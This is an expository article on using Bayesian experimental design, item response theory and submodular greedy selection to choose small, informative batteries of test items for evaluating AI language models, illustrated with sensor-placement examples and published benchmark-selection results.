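# Bayesian experimental design for capability evaluations: fixed batteries and adaptive tests

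## Capability evaluation as a problem of placing measurements

Bayesian experimental design is a statistical method for choosing which measurements to make when making all of them is impractical. A statistician writes down current knowledge as a probability distribution, estimates how much each possible measurement would narrow it, and makes the measurements expected to narrow it most. Engineers use the method to decide where on a structure to mount sensors. Designers of computerised exams use a version of it to pick the next question for each candidate, and researchers have more recently applied it to tests of AI models.

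An evaluator may have thousands of test questions for a new language model but a budget for only fifty. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used six public safety benchmarks, including AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, and SafetyBench, which has 11,435 questions. There are about 10^123 ways to pick fifty prompts from AIR-Bench alone, too many to compare one by one.

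An evaluator can often run every question in a multiple-choice benchmark, but tasks in which the model works as an agent, browsing or writing code over many steps, cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full evaluation on PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500, or $475 per paper. The 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, covered nine models and nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. Doing each run eight times to average out luck would cost roughly $320,000.

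Drawing fifty questions at random is a reasonable fallback, but it ranks models unreliably when the pool is easy. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts written by people, Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Fifty random prompts would produce fewer than three unsafe answers on average from any of those 67 models, so the ranking of two of them would depend on one or two prompts.

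### Items, batteries and designs

An item is one question or task, such as a chemistry question, a harmful request that the model should refuse, or a piece of software with a bug to fix. The evaluator usually marks each response as a pass or a fail. The battery is the set of items that the evaluator runs. Some methods choose whole benchmarks instead of individual questions or tasks, in which case each benchmark counts as an item and its average score replaces the pass or fail.

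The AI model under test is the target model. Reference models are models that somebody evaluated earlier, and their results show how the items behave: which ones are hard, which ones go together, which ones almost every model passes. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used the public results of 102 language models for this purpose. Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, and in each trial they set ten aside to stand in for target models. (The word "model" is unavoidably ambiguous in this field. Target and reference models are AI systems; the Gaussian score model and the response model, which come below, are formulas.)

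In a fixed, or static, design, the evaluator chooses the whole battery before the target model answers any items. An adaptive design is a rule for choosing the next item based on the answers so far. In the version Hofmann and colleagues use, the evaluator estimates the target model's ability, runs the item most informative at that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Two target models will therefore generally receive different items.

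An evaluator designing a fixed battery can study the reference models for weeks and choose fifty excellent items, but has to choose them without seeing the target model's answers. Spagliardi and colleagues note that a fixed subset is ready to use on any model without further computation, but that some of its items will be much too easy or too hard for some models.

### Knowledge before and after an answer

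Suppose target models come in two grades, strong and weak, and the evaluator thinks a new one is equally likely to be either. This 50–50 split is the prior, the probability distribution over the unknown grade before any answers are seen. A strong model passes a certain item 80% of the time and a weak one 30%, and the new model passes it. Bayes' rule multiplies each grade's prior probability by the probability of the observed answer given that grade, then rescales the results to sum to one. The probability that the model is strong is now 0.40/0.55, or 73%. The updated distribution is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next item.

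Entropy measures the uncertainty in a distribution, usually in bits. The 50–50 prior has an entropy of 1 bit and the 73–27 posterior has 0.85, so the pass removed 0.15 bits of uncertainty. A fail would have cut the probability of "strong" to 22% and the entropy to 0.76 bits. The evaluator can calculate both reductions in entropy before running the item. Their average, weighted by the probability of each result, is the expected information gain, one of several quantities that the evaluator can try to maximise when selecting items.

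Ability is a matter of degree. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Learning*, a textbook chapter on estimating abilities from benchmark data, gives a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 as the standard prior. Under this prior, most models lie within a couple of units of average. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, and halving the standard deviation reduces the entropy by exactly one bit.

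### Fifty-four thermometers

Between 28 February and 5 April 2004, 54 wireless sensors in the Intel Berkeley Research lab recorded temperature, humidity, light and voltage every 31 seconds. MIT CSAIL's *Intel Lab Data* contains the log of about 2.3 million readings. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) uses this lab as its running example of the sensor-placement problem, which is to choose locations for a few sensors so that their readings best predict the temperature everywhere else.

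The simplest approach gives each sensor a disk of fixed radius and tries to cover the floor with disks. Krause and colleagues argue that this gets the physics wrong. The correlations between temperatures in the lab do not form neat circles, and a spot too far from any single sensor for a good prediction may still be predictable from several of them together. They therefore start from a pilot deployment, a temporary set of sensors whose readings show which locations warm and cool together. From these they estimate a covariance for every pair of locations and treat all the temperatures jointly as normal. (The extension of this to every point on the floor is the Gaussian process of their title.)

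The same assumption gives the Gaussian score model, the first of the two statistical models that matter here. Let x be the readings at the chosen locations and m their means. Let K be the matrix of covariances among those locations, and c the list of covariances between each of them and some unsensed location, which has mean m₀ and variance v. Given the readings, the temperature at the unsensed location is normal, with

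mean = m₀ + cᵀK⁻¹(x − m)

variance = v − cᵀK⁻¹c

With a single sensor, the formulas reduce to ordinary regression. Suppose the temperatures at two spots each average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and their correlation is 0.9. If the sensor at one spot reads 23 °C, the prediction for the other is 22.7 °C, and the standard deviation of the error falls from 2 °C to 0.87 °C. With a correlation of 0.3, it would fall only to 1.91 °C, so the sensor would be nearly useless for that spot. With several sensors, K⁻¹ accounts for redundancy, so two thermometers on the same shelf don't count as two independent pieces of evidence.

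The readings x do not appear in the variance formula. If the sensor had read 17 °C, the prediction would have been 17.3 °C, but the leftover error would still have been 0.87 °C. Krause and colleagues point this out on their map of the lab, where two central areas without sensors have a high variance whatever the temperature. If the covariances are accurate, we can compute, before switching on any sensors, how uncertain each placement would leave every location.

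The method therefore depends heavily on the covariances. Krause and colleagues used 46 of the sensors, with three days of data for estimation and the next two for testing. They compared a covariance that depends only on the distance between two points with a more flexible one that can vary across the room. The flexible covariance, estimated from ten pilot sensors, gave predictions about as accurate as the distance-only one estimated from forty. Distance on the floor plan was a poor substitute for data on which sensors' readings vary together. This is encouraging for applying the method to test items, which have no floor plan.

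*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applies the formulas to AI benchmarks. Its largest score table covers 5,452 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 57 subjects. Smola rescales each subject to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference models, so the covariances between subjects are correlations. He estimates these for every pair of subjects and uses them to predict a target model's scores on untested subjects from its scores on tested ones. If college chemistry and high-school chemistry correlate at 0.9, a model one standard deviation above average on the first should be 0.9 above average on the second, give or take 0.44. The MMLU scores are highly redundant, with two weighted combinations of the 57 subjects accounting for 90% of the variance.

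Statistical tests reject normality for scores on most of the benchmarks that Smola examined. Even so, given the correct means and covariances, the formula for the predicted score still has the smallest average squared error of any linear predictor, whatever the shape of the distribution. But without normality, the remaining uncertainty may differ between target models depending on their scores.

### Pass or fail

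A single item has only two outcomes, and a bell curve is a poor description of a coin flip. Psychometricians, the statisticians of human testing, dealt with this decades ago by means of response models: formulas for the chance of passing an item. The simplest is the Rasch model, after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b on the same scale, and sets the chance of a pass at

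p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. The probability depends only on the difference θ − b. As Stanford AIMS Lab notes, adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the probabilities, so the zero of the scale is a convention. Researchers usually set the average to zero.

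Response models also assume that a target model's answers to different items are independent given its ability. When ability is unknown, the answers are related because they all depend on it. For example, if two items have difficulty 0 and the target model's ability has a standard normal prior, its chance of passing the second item is 50% before any answer and 59% after it passes the first, because the pass is evidence of higher ability. Response models predict results on unrun items in the same way.

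Items also differ in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. The two-parameter logistic model adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around the item's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a = 1 this is the Rasch model. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the low-discrimination items in their benchmarks were mislabelled, and a strong model has no particular advantage on mislabelled items. Spagliardi and colleagues preferred the two-parameter version for safety prompts because discrimination varied so much between prompts. In both studies θ is a single number per benchmark. Ability can also be a list of numbers, one per skill, but Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they tried that.

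How much does one answer contribute to an estimate of θ? Fisher information measures how precisely an item's answer locates ability near a given value. In the two-parameter model it is

I = a²p(1 − p)

An item's information is largest where θ = b, at a²/4. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Fifty items with a = 1 that the target model passes half the time give a total of 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, for a standard error of 0.28. If the model passed each item 95% of the time, the total would be about 2.4 and the standard error 0.65. Matching the information from the first fifty items would take about 263 of these easier ones. This is why it helps to choose items, though doing so requires knowing roughly where θ is.

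An item's discrimination, a, complicates the choice. At its own difficulty, an item with a = 2 supplies four times as much information as one with a = 1 (1.00 against 0.25), but two units away it supplies less (0.07 against 0.10). Highly discriminating items are therefore the most useful when their difficulty is close to the model's ability, and less useful than other items when it is far away. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense sentence completion, by simulating a language model whose ability rises from −7 to +7 during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end, and no small set of items was suitable throughout.

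The evaluator combines the response model with the prior to get a posterior. This posterior has no closed form, but with a single ability a computer can quickly calculate it by numerical integration. With a standard normal prior and a Rasch item of difficulty 0, a pass moves the posterior mean to 0.41 and a fail moves it to −0.41. Either result reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.91. With the same prior and an item of difficulty 2, a pass is unexpected and moves the mean to 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.93. A fail is expected, so it moves the mean only to −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Unlike in the thermometer example, the remaining uncertainty depends on the answer, though the difference here is tiny. The shift in the mean matters more because it changes which item is most informative to run next.

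### From sensors to items

Smola explicitly treats benchmarks as the sensors and replaces the spatial covariance with correlations estimated from past models. The full correspondence follows.

| Sensor placement | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Location where a sensor could go | Item that the evaluator could run |
| Sensor reading | Pass, fail or score of the target model |
| Field: the temperature over the whole floor | Ability profile: the target model's standing on everything of interest |
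| Spatial covariance, from a pilot deployment | Correlation between items across reference models |
| Unsensed location | Unrun item |

The table fits the Gaussian score model best, since both sides of it are about predicting what nobody measured. An evaluator with a response model usually wants to estimate the hidden ability behind all the answers instead. Sensor placement can have a similar goal. *Exploiting Convexification for Bayesian Optimal Sensor Placement by Maximization of Mutual Information* (Bhattacharyya and Beck, 2019) places motion sensors on a simulated fifty-storey building to learn the parameters of a structural model, such as the stiffness of its parts, rather than to predict the motion of the floors without sensors. One of its cases has more than 47 trillion possible configurations, still far fewer than AIR-Bench has.

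Bhattacharyya and Beck also explain how entropy and Fisher information are related. Given enough data, the posterior is close to normal, with a variance of about one divided by the Fisher information. Its entropy then falls as the logarithm of the information rises, so the placement that leaves the least entropy also collects the most information. With several parameters, this is the placement that gives the information matrix its largest determinant. The approximation can be quite bad after three answers from a language model, but it is usually serviceable after fifty, provided the items were not all far too easy or too hard.

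The analogy is loose in three ways. First, answers to items are often binary, whereas temperatures vary continuously. Second, an engineer can guess without any data that two thermometers a metre apart will agree, but items have no natural map, so the relation between two questions has to come from the reference models, along with any calibration errors they introduce. Third, an evaluator can write new items to gain information, whereas an engineer can't add rooms to the laboratory for that purpose. Smola advises benchmark designers that a new benchmark adds information when the existing ones, taken together, predict it poorly.

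### Origins

The three main ingredients come from three different fields. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, combined the measure of information that Claude Shannon had devised for communication with a prior distribution over the unknown parameters, and used the result to compare experiments. Lindley was concerned with experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" and where no immediate decision depends on the outcome. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) still credits the expected information gain to that paper. Caselton and Zidek (1984), in *Optimal monitoring network designs*, treated the choice of monitoring stations as a decision problem and worked it out for a field with a multivariate normal distribution. Krause and colleagues took their criterion from that paper,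 favouring the stations whose readings carry the most information about the places without a station.

Adaptive tests developed separately, in educational measurement. Owen (1969), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tailored Testing*, a research report for the Educational Testing Service, put a normal prior on the examinee's ability, derived the mean and variance of the posterior after each right or wrong answer, and chose each next item to keep the expected squared error small. The response model allowed for lucky guesses. The true posterior is not normal, but the procedure treats it as normal after each answer to keep the arithmetic within reach of the computers of the day. The journal version, *A Bayesian Sequential Procedure for Quantal Response* (Owen, 1975), brought the method to the wider statistical profession. Chang and Ying (2009), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response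 Theory Models*, later analysed adaptive testing under logistic response models as a problem in sequential design. Hofmann and colleagues drew on this tradition for language models in 2025, and Spagliardi and colleagues extended their method to safety benchmarks the following year.

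## What a good selection of tests should maximise

Let θ be whatever the evaluator wants to know, y the answer to a test and H the entropy. Lindley's expected information gain is then

I(θ; y) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)]

where E averages over the answers that might come back. This is the mutual information between θ and y, and it is the same in both directions. By Bayes' rule, p(θ | y)/p(θ) equals p(y | θ)/p(y). Taking logarithms and averaging over all combinations of θ and y gives

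I(θ; y) = H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of computing both versions. The second is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that would remain even if θ were known, which is due to chance. It is usually much easier to compute with pass/fail items, because y has only two possible values however complicated θ is.

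In the earlier example, strong models pass the item 80% of the time and weak ones 30%. If both grades are equally likely, the overall chance of a pass is 55%, so the result has 0.99 bits of entropy. If the evaluator already knew the grade, the result would still have 0.72 bits of entropy for a strong model and 0.88 for a weak one, or 0.80 on average. The item's expected information gain is the difference between 0.99 and 0.80, or 0.19 bits.

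### The one-bit ceiling

A pass/fail item yields at most one bit of information on average, whatever the unknown is, because an answer with two possible values has an entropy of at most one bit, and the term for luck, which is subtracted from that entropy, can't be negative. Fifty such items therefore yield at most fifty bits on average.

An item yields the maximum of one bit only if the chance of a pass is 50% beforehand and θ fully determines the result. Real items yield much less. With a standard normal prior on ability, a Rasch item of difficulty 0 meets the first condition but yields only 0.14 bits, because a model of average ability passes or fails it by chance. Reducing the standard deviation of the ability estimate to a quarter of its prior value requires two bits. At one bit per item, this would take two items, but under the Rasch model it takes about sixty, even if the difficulty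 of each item exactly matches the ability of the model being tested.

Uncertainty about an item's result is a poor guide by itself to whether the item is worth running. If a grading script marks responses right or wrong with equal probability, whatever they say, the evaluator is as uncertain as possible about the result, but running the item reveals nothing about the model's capability.

Tests with finer scores can yield more information. A task marked on four levels, for example, can yield up to two bits. For numerical readings with normal noise, *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (Chen, Ji and Saibaba, 2026) gives the gain as ½ log det(I + K/η²), where K is the covariance of the true values at the sensors and η² is the noise variance. Suppose models' true scores on a 100-question benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the chance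 selection of questions adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The formula then gives 1.7 bits for the whole benchmark, which is more than the one-bit maximum for a single right-or-wrong question but little for a hundred of them.

### Information about what?

Rainforth and colleagues point out that θ need not be a parameter of the model. It can be an ability, a list of abilities, the target model's average on a full benchmark, or its answers to items that nobody will run. The choice matters because it can change how the same tests rank.

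Suppose a new model is equally likely to be weak, medium or strong, and that such models average 20%, 85% and 90% respectively on a large benchmark. Weak models always fail item X and all others pass it, while only strong models pass item Y. Each item gives 0.92 bits of information about ability, so they tie on that criterion. But an evaluator who wants to report the benchmark average should run X, which leaves a typical error of 2 percentage points, compared with 27 for Y. The error is smaller because X can only leave the evaluator unsure between 85% and 90%, whereas Y can leave them unsure between 20% and 85%.

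The rankings can also conflict. If a weak model passes X one time in twenty by luck, X's information about ability drops to 0.81 bits, less than Y's, but X still predicts the average much better, with an error of 9 points against Y's 27. An evaluator who only has to decide whether the model clears the threshold for "strong" should run Y.

### Measuring what is left unexplained

When the tests are whole benchmarks and the Gaussian score model applies, every criterion is a function of the correlation matrix. Write R for that matrix, A for the selected benchmarks and U for the unselected ones. The errors in predicting U from A have the residual covariance

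S = R_UU − R_UA R_AA⁻¹ R_AU

The diagonal of S holds the remaining variance of each unselected benchmark, and the off-diagonal entries hold the covariances between their errors. A good selection makes S small, but there are several ways to measure the size of a matrix.

One option is to minimise the determinant of S, the residual covariance matrix of the unselected scores, which statisticians call D-optimality. For a fixed number of picks, this is equivalent to maximising the entropy of the selected scores, because log det S = log det R − log det R_AA. It therefore favours benchmarks that predict each other badly. The formula from Chen and colleagues also rewards entropy when the noise is small and equal everywhere. The drawback is that the determinant depends on proportional changes in variance, so halving a residual variance of 0.02 counts as much as halving one of 0.8, although the second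 reduces the squared error forty times as much.

The trace, or A-optimality, adds up the residual variances instead. Smola calls the corresponding objective explained variance. Each of the N benchmarks contributes the share of its variance that the selected ones jointly explain, with a selected benchmark contributing 1. If the correlations are right, the total F fixes the expected R² of the predictions, the share of the variance in the unselected scores that they explain:

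R² = (F − k)/(N − k)

where k is the number selected. An evaluator who will judge the battery by squared error on unrun benchmarks is already committed to this criterion. (E-optimality, which completes the classical trio, looks only at the largest eigenvalue of the error covariance.)

Mutual information between the selected and unselected scores is ½ log(det R_UU / det S). Unlike entropy, it does not reward uncertainty about the selected benchmarks themselves. When adding benchmarks one at a time, the evaluator picks the one that the already selected benchmarks predict poorly and the other unselected benchmarks predict well.

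Facility location needs no determinant or inverse. The name comes from the problem of opening a few warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Each benchmark counts only its best stand-in among those selected:

F = Σⱼ maxᵢ max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

where j runs over all benchmarks, i over the selected ones, and r is their correlation. If we square the correlations, the total can never exceed explained variance, because a joint regression predicts at least as well as its best single member. Facility location also comes with a guarantee for greedy selection that explained variance lacks. Both are coverage criteria, in that they score a selection by how well it predicts everything on the list.

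Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, applied facility location to 61,498 individual prompts from 35 benchmarks, measuring similarity from the prompts' text alone. They checked how well the selected prompts reproduced 18 models' scores in five areas such as coding and mathematics. With 80 prompts, the average relative error was 14%, against 21% for random prompts. Choosing the 80 hardest prompts gave an error of 69%.

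### Seven benchmarks and two picks

Suppose a suite has seven benchmarks. A1, A2 and A3 correlate with each other at 0.9, and D1, D2 and D3 correlate with each other at 0.8. Each A correlates with each D at 0.2. The seventh, O, is uncorrelated with the other six. The evaluator can run only two.

Both coverage criteria and mutual information select A1 first. Entropy is tied at the first step because every standardised benchmark has the same variance, so we assume it also selects A1. A1 alone explains 81% of the variance of A2 and A3, 4% of the variance of each D, and none of the variance of O.

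Maximising entropy now adds O, because A1 leaves all of O's variance unexplained but only 96% of D1's. O doesn't predict any other benchmark, so only A1 helps predict the five unselected benchmarks, and the expected R² is (2 × 0.81 + 3 × 0.04)/5 = 0.35.

Explained variance adds D1. The share of D2 that A1 and D1 jointly explain is

(0.2² + 0.8² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2²) = 0.64

and the same holds for D3. A2 and A3 stay at 0.81 and O at zero, for an expected R² of (2 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.64)/5 = 0.58. The hopeless O now counts among the targets, and the selection still does much better.

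| Second pick, after A1 | D1 | O | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left unexplained by A1 (entropy takes the largest) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Gain in mutual information, in bits | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gain in facility location | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Expected R² on the unselected benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

In this example, mutual information selects the right second benchmark but the wrong third one. Both coverage criteria select O third. An evaluator who cares about O has to run it, because no other benchmark gives information about how a model does on it. Under mutual information, O's gain is exactly zero at every step, so the criterion selects a near-duplicate of an already chosen benchmark instead.

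Coverage depends on how many similar benchmarks the suite contains. If somebody publishes a D4 just like the other Ds, the first pick under both coverage criteria switches from A1 to D1, even though the underlying skills haven't changed. If each group measures one skill plus independent noise, A1 gives 1.7 bits of information about the two skills and D1 gives 1.2, with or without D4. So the test that is most informative about abilities can differ from the one that best predicts unrun tests, even when every correlation is known exactly. Prediction gives the most weight to the most common kind of test in the suite, so an evaluator who doesn't want that should trim or reweight the list of targets before choosing tests.

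### Thermometers and rain gauges

The case against maximising entropy predates language models. Krause and colleagues began with the criterion of leaving as little joint entropy as possible at the locations without sensors. Because the total entropy is fixed, this means putting sensors where the readings have the most entropy. In practice, that spreads them as far apart as possible and puts many along the walls. A thermometer on the boundary gives less information about the building, because much of the area around it lies outside.

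They preferred Caselton and Zidek's criterion, the mutual information between the sensed and unsensed locations, which favours central positions. They tested this criterion and entropy on the Intel lab temperatures and on daily rainfall in 167 regions of Washington and Oregon from 1949 to 1994. They used the earlier data to choose locations and the later data to measure prediction errors. Mutual information gave smaller errors for almost every number of thermometers. On the rainfall data, entropy often needed several more gauges to match it. Placements that covered the lab with disks of 5-metre radius did worse than those based on the estimated covariances.

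Another experiment measured prediction error at particular places, 12 in the lab and a quarter of the rainfall regions. Only the D-, A- and E-optimal designs took these targets into account. Mutual information still had the lowest error on the full set of rainfall regions and, except with a single sensor, in the lab. On a subset of 111 regions, D-optimality had slightly lower error.

I would be careful about counting this result against the trace. Nobody had a good algorithm for choosing whole sensors under the classical criteria, so Krause and colleagues solved a relaxed problem that allows fractions of a sensor and took the locations with the largest fractions. The test therefore evaluated that shortcut as much as A-optimality. They also gave no error bars, because successive readings are too dependent for the usual ones to be very informative. The comparison with entropy is cleaner, because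 they used the same greedy procedure for both criteria.

### Eleven tables of benchmark scores

Smola applied the same criteria to AI benchmarks, using 11 tables of public scores. Most of the analysis uses four of them. The MMLU table is complete. MTEB covers 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, with 77% of the scores present. A merged table combines nine leaderboards and covers 118 models on 114 benchmarks, with 31% of the scores present. BenchPress covers 83 models on 49 benchmarks, with 34% present.

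Five times over, he divided the models in each table at random into ten groups, and each group in turn played the part of new models while the rest served as reference models. Every method worked on the same 50 splits with the same estimated correlations and the same formula for prediction, so differences in R² come from the choice of benchmarks. With five benchmarks selected, the average R² on the unselected ones was:

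| Table | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Merged leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Each pair of methods was compared 32 times, across 11 tables and selections of three, five and ten benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 comparisons and never significantly worse, and its record against entropy was the same. Explained variance beat facility location in six, but by at most 0.005. Smola widened the confidence intervals to allow for overlapping training data but did not correct for the number of comparisons, and some of the tables share models or subjects. I think the ranking of coverage above information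 is solid. The difference between the two coverage criteria is too small to matter to most evaluators.

The gain over random selection is often modest. On MMLU it is 0.03, because a couple of dimensions explain nearly everything and most sets of five subjects capture them. On the merged leaderboards it is 0.05, which is within the noise. The gain tends to be largest when very few tests are selected. On MTEB, facility location beat random selection by 0.157 with one task and by 0.023 with five.

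Its selections are at least easy to interpret. On MMLU it chose the same five subjects in all 50 splits. Professional psychology was the best stand-in for 27 other subjects, "miscellaneous" for 21, and elementary mathematics for four. College mathematics and abstract algebra were not the best stand-in for any other subject, and it chose them because the first three covered them worst.

Mutual information does badly on the merged leaderboards because it favours benchmarks that the others predict well, and these can be poor predictors themselves. Its usual first pick was the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark graded by a language model. The other benchmarks together appear to explain 95% of the variance of that score, but the score alone predicts them with an R² of only 0.170. The usual first pick under explained variance, the astronomy questions from MMLU, reaches 0.533 on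 its own.

The two properties probably go together more often on a laboratory floor, because temperature varies smoothly and a spot that its neighbours predict well will usually predict them too. That may be why mutual information looked so good in 2008. Krause and colleagues also reported an old objection, that mutual information needs an accurate joint model of all locations, and replied that better estimation had largely dealt with it. The objection applies again here, because two-thirds of the cells are empty. But noise can't fully explain the poor results, since mutual information also trails on the complete MMLU table. The greedy search doesn't seem to be at fault either, because a randomised version with a stronger guarantee predicted no better.

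The entropy criterion can also favour contaminated benchmarks, whose test questions have leaked into training data. Smola simulated contamination by inflating one benchmark's scores for some of the models. In the most severe version, the entropy criterion selected the inflated MTEB task among its first five benchmarks in 90% of the trials. Neither coverage criterion selected the inflated benchmark that early in any trial on the three tables he used. Corrupted scores are hard to predict from the other benchmarks, and the entropy criterion favours benchmarks that are hard to predict.

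BenchPress is the table where no selection method beat random selection. Too few of its models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations reliably. Based on those estimates, the five benchmarks chosen by explained variance should have reached an R² of 0.756, but they reached −0.085, which is worse than predicting the average score for every model. The same problem appears in the merged table when the evaluator has only a tenth of its models to learn from, where facility location reaches 0.137 and random selection 0.142. An evaluator can check for this problem before paying for anything by holding out some reference models and comparing the predicted R² with the actual R² on them.

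Random splits also make prediction easier than it is in practice, where new models come later and are usually better. Smola therefore chose benchmarks using older models and predicted newer ones. With five benchmarks, facility location reached 0.718 on later models in HELM Lite, a Stanford benchmark suite, against 0.509 for mutual information. On models submitted to the second Open LLM Leaderboard from 2025 on, the figures were 0.736 and 0.706. On data from the research group Epoch AI, the better method depended on the cutoff date. Facility location had an explained variance of 0.882 against 0.286 for mutual information with a cutoff in July 2024, but 0.441 against 0.719 with one in January 2026. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because each setting is a single split and part of any such score reflects newer models doing better generally.

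Selecting tests that predict new kinds of benchmark is harder than selecting tests that predict new models, because the selection covers only the benchmarks the evaluator lists as targets. Smola hid a whole group of benchmarks, such as one type of MTEB task, and selected without it. Facility location then predicted the hidden group no better than random selection did, on both MTEB and the merged table. Including the group among the targets improved prediction on MTEB, even though the method still could not select from it.

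The best selection also depends on how many questions each test has. MMLU subjects have between 100 and 1,534 questions, so a budget of 1% of the suite, or about 140 questions, fits only one of the smallest. Choosing subjects by gain per question gave an R² of 0.836 at this budget. Following facility location's usual order and skipping subjects that didn't fit gave 0.373, well below the 0.707 from random selection. Choosing the smallest subjects first did surprisingly well, and slightly outperformed gain per question at budgets of 2% to 5%. On MTEB, accounting for test size made no significant difference.

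In the first version of his paper, Smola recommended mutual information, which seemed to beat entropy for small selections. The advantage came from entropy's first step, where all benchmarks tie and rounding errors made the choice effectively arbitrary. The same problem affected Yao and colleagues' comparison of facility location with his earlier methods. With one MMLU subject, they measured an R² of about 0.86 for facility location and 0.61 for entropy, and they noted that entropy's first pick can be arbitrarily bad. Smola now breaks the tie by explained variance, which raises entropy's R² to 0.860 as well and puts it ahead of mutual information in all 50 splits. He has withdrawn his recommendation of mutual information and adopted facility location from Yao and colleagues. Their comparison exaggerated facility location's lead over entropy at the first pick, but on MMLU it still leads at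 five and ten subjects after the correction.

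## Choosing a fixed battery in advance

There are about 10^85 ways to choose fifty items from a pool of 1,000. A computer that scored a trillion batteries per second would need roughly 3 × 10^65 years to try them all, and smarter search methods aren't reliably fast enough either. Krause and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some set of k sensors reaches a given mutual information with the unsensed locations, as earlier work had shown for entropy. No known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so evaluators settle for a battery that is provably not too far from the best.

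### Greedy selection

The usual method is greedy selection, which builds the battery one item at a time:

1. Start with an empty battery.
2. For every remaining item, compute how much the objective would rise if that item joined the battery.
3. Add the item with the largest rise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the battery has k items.

Choosing fifty items from 1,000 this way requires computing 48,775 gains. Each computation can still be slow because fifty pass/fail answers have about 10^15 possible patterns. For a large battery, an evaluator therefore has to estimate the information by simulating answers or approximate it with the Fisher information.

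Lazy evaluation skips most of the computations, provided that an item's gain can only shrink as the battery grows. The evaluator keeps a sorted list of gains from earlier rounds, each of which is an upper limit on that item's current gain. Each round starts with recomputing the gain at the top of the list. If it is still the largest, no other item can do better, and the evaluator adds the item to the battery. Otherwise, the evaluator moves the item down to its new place and recomputes the gain now at the top. This produces the same battery as recomputing every gain, except possibly when items tie. In their experiments, Krause and colleagues needed about a sixth as many computations.

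### Why the gains shrink

Krause and Guestrin proved in 2005 that information about a hidden quantity has diminishing returns if the observations are independent given that quantity. The proof is short. Let Y_A be the answers to battery A, and F(A) the information they give about ability:

F(A) = H(Y_A) − H(Y_A | θ)

Given ability, the answers are independent, so the last term is just a sum with one entry per item. When item j joins the battery, F therefore rises by

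H(y_j | Y_A) − H(y_j | θ)

This is the uncertainty about the new answer after seeing the old ones, minus the part that is due to chance.

The gain is never negative. Learning θ in addition to Y_A can't increase the average uncertainty about y_j, and once θ is known, Y_A adds no information about y_j. So H(y_j | Y_A) is at least H(y_j | θ). A function that never falls when an item is added to the battery is called monotone.

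Now take a larger battery B that contains all of A. Seeing more answers can't increase the average uncertainty about y_j either, so H(y_j | Y_B) is at most H(y_j | Y_A). The chance term is the same for both batteries. The gain from item j is therefore no larger for B than for A, which makes F submodular. *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise* (Crowley and Esnaola, 2024) proves the same two properties for normally distributed quantities that sensors read with independent noise.

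The proof of diminishing returns fails if something other than ability links the answers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be capable or not, and an automatic grader is equally likely to be strict or to pass everything. Grading one of the model's answers gives 0.31 bits about its capability. Grading a deliberately wrong answer written by the evaluator gives zero bits about the model by itself, but it shows whether the grader is strict, so the two checks together give 0.5 bits. The wrong answer is therefore more informative after the model's answer than before it, and greedy selection could easily leave it out.

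### The 63% guarantee

Let O be the best battery of k items and OPT its information. Suppose greedy selection has chosen battery A so far. Adding all of O to A would bring the total to at least OPT, because F is monotone. By diminishing returns, the gain from adding all of O is at most the sum of the gains from adding each of its items to A alone. At least one of those items must therefore add (OPT − F(A))/k or more, and the greedy pick adds at least as much as that item.

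So each pick closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always less than 1/e, and

F(greedy) ≥ (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) · OPT ≥ (1 − 1/e) · OPT ≈ 0.63 · OPT

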